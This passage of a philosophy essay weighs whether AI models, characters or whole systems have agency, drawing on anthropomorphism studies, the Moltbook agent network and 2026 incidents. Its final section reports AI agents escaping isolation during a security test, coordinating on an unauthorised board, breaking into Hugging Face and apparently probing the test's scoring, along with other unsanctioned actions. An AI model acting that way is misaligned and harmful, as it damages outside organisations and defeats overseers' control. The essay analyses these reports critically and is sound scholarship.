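The trained model by itself is the weakest candidate for genuine agency, because a stored file does nothing. It may still count as an agent under Butlin's criterion when it runs, since training on the consequences of its outputs shaped its dispositions. But a single run may end after one command, whose purpose depends on text from elsewhere. People who look only at the model can therefore easily conclude that the agency is illusory or comes from whoever wrote the text.

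If the agent is the character, its agency could be illusory, genuine or conditioned. It is illusory if the character is a fiction, but may be genuine if the character is a real pattern with goals that guide behaviour. In Keeling and Street's version, the character also depends on a user who takes part in the conversation, which is a form of conditioned agency. That dependence is plausible for a companion chatbot but harder to see in the invoice case, because the programmer was away during the repair and most of the replies to the coding agent's outputs were test results.

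The case for genuine agency is strongest for the whole system, because it contains the record of the goal, a model that can find the next step and the tools to carry it out. It also contains instructions that the programmer and the company wrote, and a defender of conditioned agency will say that people are still acting through them. But an employee's memory of her manager's instructions is part of her. Once the programmer's request counts as part of the agent, its influence on the edit is no longer outside control, although the programmer can always send another request.

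## Why people see agency in machines, and what deployed agents show

The programmer says "it changed my settings" without deciding whether she means a model, a character or a whole system. She might say the same about a spreadsheet. People see agency quickly and on little evidence. This supports the view that artefacts' agency is illusory, because it explains why machines would seem to act even if none of them did.

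### How little it takes

In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed students a short film in which two triangles and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens and closes. They asked 34 students to write down what happened. Only one described the film purely in terms of shapes. The others described living beings, usually people, who chased, fought and hid from one another. The students were right that there were purposes behind the movements, but these were the purposes of the film-makers who planned the movements.

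Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published a conversation program called ELIZA in 1966. It searched the user's sentence for keywords and turned parts of it into a reply. A user who mentioned her mother might get a request to say more about her family, although nothing in the program represented what a mother is. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room while she talked to it.

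Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner studied such impressions more systematically in 2007. They asked more than 2,000 people to compare 13 characters, including a baby, a dog, God and a robot, on 18 mental capacities. The answers varied along two dimensions, which the researchers called experience (capacities such as hunger, fear and pain) and agency (self-control, memory, planning and thought). People gave the robot moderate agency and almost no experience. But desire fell under experience, so "agency" in this sense leaves out half of what the standard theory of action requires. People who attribute this kind of agency to a machine may think it plans without thinking it wants anything.

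People's answers about chatbots' agency depend on how the question is asked. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of how chatbots apologise, asked people whether chatbots are responsible for what they do. The most common reason people gave, at about 39%, was that chatbots are only code and have no agency. Yet participants rated chatbots' agency as moderate on average. Perhaps people using a rating scale think about how much agency a chatbot has, but feel freer to reject the idea when answering an open question.

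The way a machine is described can also change people's impressions of it, even when the machine stays the same. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, randomly assigned 470 American adults to watch one of three five-minute videos or none. The videos presented language models as machines, tools or companions, following Dennett's physical, design and intentional stances. Participants then rated how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things and feeling tired. Those who watched the companion video gave higher ratings than the other groups, and the result held nine months later in a second study with 604 people. The machine and tool videos did not change the ratings.

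Some people even blame the machine. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 mock jurors to divide the fault in invented cases, such as a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice. Although the jurors had learned beforehand that legal fault involves a lack of care, a causal contribution and foreseeable harm, 36% assigned some fault to the AI system itself. When the researchers explained that the system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, the jurors often moved its share to the victim or the user. The explanation concerned only the law, so they may still have seen the system as an agent. But blaming the system does not prove that they ever saw it as one, because the questionnaire listed it beside three human or corporate parties, and people also blame faulty lifts. Earlier experiments that Nguyen and colleagues cite found less blame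 for an automated driver in one comparison and more in another.

### The debunking argument

If people would see agency in a chatbot whether or not it had any, then seeing it is no evidence that it is there. This is a debunking argument, which undermines a belief by explaining how people come to hold it. Let A mean that the system is an agent and S that people see it as one. Bayes' rule gives

P(A | S) / P(not A | S) = [P(S | A) / P(S | not A)] × [P(A) / P(not A)].

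Suppose, with invented numbers, that people would see agency in 95% of chatbots that had it and in 90% of those that did not. The ratio of these two rates is about 1.06. Someone who thought a chatbot was 50% likely to have agency should therefore raise that estimate only to about 51% after noticing that it seems like an agent.

However, she should not move her probability towards zero. A broken smoke alarm that rings all day is not evidence for or against a fire. Similarly, the argument removes a reason to believe that chatbots act, but it doesn't show that the belief is false. A sceptic who wants that conclusion has to start from a low probability and justify it with another argument, such as the enactivists' argument about self-maintenance or Searle's about understanding.

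The argument also does not weaken evidence that is independent of people's impression that somebody is there. For example, an engineer can alter a state inside a model and record a change in its outputs.

Some impressions of agency are better evidence than others. Heider and Simmel's students saw a fight because the shapes moved in response to one another, and they would have had much less reason to see one in shapes that drifted at random. For most of history, conversation was excellent evidence of agency, because only people could converse. It became poor evidence once programmers could make machines converse, and it is especially poor for language models, which learn from human writing. Persistence through a series of failed steps is a better sign, because it is harder to produce in a system that pursues no goal.

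### Agency that people miss

People may also overlook agency where it exists. Crook, in *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, gives the example of a recommender system, a program that chooses which videos a website offers next. Engineers have trained it by reinforcement learning to increase the time people spend watching. It adapts to each viewer and learns strategies that increase viewing time over many videos, so it would probably count as an agent by Butlin's criterion. According to the psychological research that Crook cites, people recognise agents by features such as a body, self-propelled movement, visible goals and persistence over time. The recommender has a goal but shows few of the other signs. It has no body, does nothing until someone opens the site, and appears on the screen as a row of pictures.

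A runner who meets a growling dog will slow down or change her route, because she recognises something whose aims may conflict with hers. A viewer who wants an early night takes no precautions against a site's recommender, even though it succeeds by its own measure when she stays up. Crook argues that failing to recognise the recommender in this way helps explain compulsive use of such sites.

That would require viewers who did recognise an agent to be more careful, and Crook concedes that the evidence is only suggestive. Experiments have found that the way a system is described changes how people respond to it, but they have not shown that calling it an agent makes people cautious. Chen and colleagues' second study found that people who had watched the *machine* video relied less on self-contradictory answers. This is some evidence against Crook, although a companion is an agent that people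 trust, and his argument concerns systems whose goals conflict with the user's.

Whatever its effect on viewing habits, the recommender limits what a sceptic can infer from appearances. If people recognise agents by signs that are not reliably linked to goal pursuit, then a system's not looking like an agent is no better evidence that it lacks agency than its looking like one is evidence that it has agency.

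### Moltbook and the people behind it

The social network Moltbook was a large public test of these impressions in 2026. It opened in late January and works much like the forum Reddit, but only AI agents were supposed to post. An owner installs OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs a language-model agent on the owner's computer, and adds Moltbook's instruction files. A timer called the heartbeat then starts the agent at intervals to read the forum and perhaps post. Within days, posts appeared in which agents discussed their own consciousness, announced a religion called Crustafarianism and declared humanity obsolete. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) quotes Elon Musk calling Moltbook "the very early stages of the singularity".

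Many of the agents showed little or no activity. The security firm Wiz found the site's database open to anyone and reported that about 17,000 people controlled the site's 1.5 million registered agents. The news site 404 Media found that people could use the exposed system to post as any agent. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) reports that only 184,909 agents posted or commented in the first eight months. The number active each week peaked near 124,000 during the launch, then fell by more than 90%.

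The number of agents each person ran is less clear. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) examined 106,916 X accounts that owners had linked to agents, and found that nearly all were linked to just one. Both findings could be right, since mass registration may have produced agents that never did anything, and one person can open several X accounts.

The agents resembled people in their collective behaviour. De Marzo and colleagues found that a few posts attracted most of the comments, and that new comments on a post became rarer as it aged, at roughly the rate researchers had measured on Twitter. This does not show that each agent resembles a person, because a feed that favours new and popular posts might produce much the same pattern from quite simple participants.

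### What the timing of posts can reveal

Li tried to separate posts that agents made on schedule from posts that people prompted. An agent that follows its heartbeat should post at fairly even intervals, whereas a person prompts an agent whenever the mood takes them. Li therefore calculated the coefficient of variation for each author, which is the standard deviation of the intervals between posts divided by their mean:

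CoV = σ / μ.

Suppose two agents each post five times in 16 hours, so the mean interval between posts is 4 hours for both. The first agent's intervals are 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours. Their standard deviation is about 0.71, which divided by the mean gives about 0.18. The second agent's intervals are 0.5, 12, 1 and 2.5 hours, with a standard deviation of about 4.68 and a ratio of about 1.17. Li classed agents with a ratio below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced, so the first agent would be classed as autonomous and the second as human-influenced.

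Of 55,932 authors, 9,838 had posted at least five times, the minimum for the calculation. Among these, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced, and the rest fell in between. Li also looked for the first appearance of six widespread themes, including consciousness, Crustafarianism and hostility to humans. None began with a clearly autonomous agent.

"Autonomous" here means only that the agent operates independently. The owner chose the agent's model and wrote or accepted its instructions, and someone else set the timer. By this measure, an alarm clock that rings every four hours would score zero, the most autonomous score.

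The measure can also rate an agent as less autonomous for the behaviour that looks most like choosing. An agent might wake every four hours, read the forum and post only when it finds something worth answering. If it posts with probability p each time it wakes, independently of the other times, its coefficient is √(1 − p). An agent that posts half the time scores about 0.71 and falls outside Li's autonomous group, although nobody has prompted it. To stay in that group, it would have to post more than three-quarters of the times it wakes.

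Sources also disagree about the interval between checks. Li describes a minimum of four hours throughout, while Zerhoudi and colleagues found that Moltbook shortened the interval to 30 minutes on 5 February, in the middle of the two weeks that Li studied. An agent that posted at every check could have ten intervals of four hours before the change and 80 of half an hour after it. Its intervals would have a mean of 0.89 hours, a standard deviation of 1.10 hours and a coefficient of variation of about 1.24, so Li's method would class the agent as human-influenced even though it posted exactly on schedule.

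Irregular timing need not come from a person at a keyboard, because fast automated accounts can be irregular too. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined the 100 most active agents that were still running near the end of their study and found that 99 were irregular, with bursts of activity separated by pauses. One had produced 58,995 posts and comments with a median interval of 0.012 seconds, which no person could do by typing prompts. These results are not directly comparable with Li's, which covered only posts.

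Li's other evidence doesn't settle the matter, because timing had no significant association with promotional language and other signs in the posts' content, or with the characteristics of the owners' accounts. Li infers that the signals measure different kinds of human influence. That may be so, but neither of the other signals then supports the timing measure.

Li relies mainly on evidence from a shutdown after the security breach, when every agent's login stopped working. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% of the agents that posted had irregular timing, and Li concludes that agents directed by people came back first. But the paper also reports that the share of agents with regular timing rose to 47.9% over the next few days, and attributes this to scheduled agents returning before people did. The order of return is weak evidence in any case, because a person had to log each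 agent in again. Li wrote the paper in under three weeks and warns that it may contain errors.

The finding about viral themes is weaker than it sounds. Li could classify the timing of only four of the six originators, and four authors drawn at random from those with enough posts would have about a 51% chance (0.847⁴) of including none that looked autonomous. The decline of some themes after the restart seems to be stronger evidence, since hostile posts fell from 0.43% of all posts to 0.06%. But three-quarters of the agents that had looked autonomous in the first period also disappeared, so a theme could have faded even if no person had prompted it.

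The text given to agents could also explain their talk about consciousness, without an awakening or a person behind each post. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Wilson, Dang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the default personality file from an April 2026 version of OpenClaw, which begins, "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." Moltbook's instructions suggested starting a discussion about life as an AI agent. An agent that receives such text could post about its emerging self on a perfectly regular schedule whether or not it had a self to report, so the posts are poor evidence that it has one.

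### Changing the instructions

If people control these agents through standing instructions, changing the instructions should change what the agents do. Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 41 archived copies of Moltbook's three instruction files and identified six changes. For most of these changes, they compared activity in the week before and the week after.

| Date in 2026 | Change | What followed |
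|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Limit on comments per day, with a pause between them | No visible effect |
| 5 February | A check every 30 minutes instead of every four hours | The share of posts that received a comment fell from 90.1% to 32.0% |
| 8 February | Caps on what agents could do in their first 24 hours | New agents' first-day actions fell by 88% |
| 14 February | A ban on cryptocurrency promotion in the main community | Such posts fell by 83% |
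| 25 February | A puzzle before posts became visible, and looser rules on following other agents | Posts rose by 160%, and the share flagged as spam nearly doubled |
| About 1 March | A new checklist, with a rule against posting just because time had passed | Posts fell by 48% |

Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that hard constraints work immediately, while agents ignore soft guidance until it becomes a step in their checklist. The files recommended upvoting good contributions, for example, but 97.3% of comments received no upvotes.

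The general point is plausible, but some of the evidence is weaker than the percentages make it look. If Moltbook's server enforced the caps on new agents, the 88% drop is not evidence that the agents followed instructions, because they could not have done more. The ban on cryptocurrency promotion was an instruction in plain English, but the share of such posts in the main community fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%. Nearly all activity there was collapsing at the time, so the number of cryptocurrency posts would have fallen by about 80% even if their share had stayed the same.

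The March checklist is a better test of the claim about explicit steps, and the results are mixed. It told agents to upvote what they enjoyed, and the share of comments with an upvote rose slightly, from 4.4% to 4.8%. It also told them to prioritise replying to activity on their own posts, but the share of threads in which the author took part fell from 13.1% to 12.7%. The data cover only four days after the change, so the effect may have come later.

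Wilson and colleagues had more control because they ran 13 of their own agents on Moltbook for a week and varied one part of the set-up at a time. The personality file made the largest difference. An agent told to speak rarely averaged about 9 words per message, one told to explain things averaged 261, and the unaltered agent averaged 92. Each version had only one agent, so small differences could be chance, but this one is very large. An agent's style seems easier to set than its interests, since the self-descriptions in *MoltNet* did little to predict what agents wrote about.

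Wilson and colleagues describe the behaviour as "configuration-driven outputs rather than intentional social acts". It could be both, since employees also act intentionally when they follow instructions. Sensitivity to instructions counts against agency only if the instructions fully explain the behaviour, with no role for the agent's own goals.

The agents' omissions are more damaging to the idea that they wanted conversation. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, 91.4% of agents that started threads never commented in them, and 97.9% of agents never posted in a community that matched their profile. Someone who wanted a discussion would normally come back to check for replies. Most of these agents did not, which is good evidence that conversation was not their goal, however sociable their messages sounded. They may still have had the goal of completing the checklist.

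### When agents do what nobody asked

On Moltbook, apparent independence often came from a person or an instruction file. In other cases in 2026, agents did things that nobody had asked for. Nguyen and colleagues mention that systems from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations' computers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated one of these incidents and published its report in August. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their computer security skills. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR judged that the agents seemed to be motivated mainly by understanding how the test's scoring program worked, not by stealing the answers.

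The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Incident reports leave out the occasions when agents kept to their task, but this count also covers the 112 runs, about 92%, with no unsanctioned action. The actions were clustered, since 19 actions scattered at random over 122 runs would fall in about 18 different runs rather than 10. Perhaps an agent that had departed from its instructions once kept following the same plan, or perhaps some runs offered more opportunities to do so.

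An agent that departs from its instructions may be independent of the people in charge, or they may just be controlling it badly. A lorry whose brakes fail and a horse that bolts are both out of control, but only the horse is acting, so loss of control is not enough for agency. It isn't necessary either, since an obedient sheepdog acts while under control.

A better sign of agency is whether a goal explains the departure. A lorry whose brakes fail does not look for another route when the first is blocked. The agents in the Hugging Face incident exchanged information and joined a common effort, and METR could name an aim that explained their behaviour. Malfunctions do not usually show this pattern, which Davidson's theory leads us to expect when an agent acts for a reason.

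But people are also most likely to overestimate agency here. METR's title mentions the agents' reasoning as well as their behaviour, and language models write fluent reasons whether or not those reasons guide them. Following List's counterfactual conditions, engineers could check this in a closed simulation by giving only some agents a complete description of the scoring. If the wish to understand the scoring explains the attack, the informed agents should have no reason to go outside the test. If they do so as often as the others, METR's account of the motive is probably wrong, and a more general habit of exploring whatever they can reach may explain the attack better.

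Even if METR is right, the agents showed only limited independence. They escaped the control people had over them at the time and chose methods their makers did not want. But their interest in the scoring probably served an aim that came from people, which was to do well in the test. The origin of a goal does not decide whose it is, but the incident is still poor evidence that the agents had formed ultimate goals of their own.

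The break-in is better evidence against the strongest version of the conditioned answer, that artefacts only ever carry out somebody's intentions. OpenAI's staff intended the agents to solve the problems in the test, and one could stretch that intention to cover whatever the agents did to get a good score. But the staff had also tried to keep the agents isolated. Anyone who attributes the break-in to the staff's intentions has to explain why their general wish for a result should count when their specific precautions against getting it this way do not.
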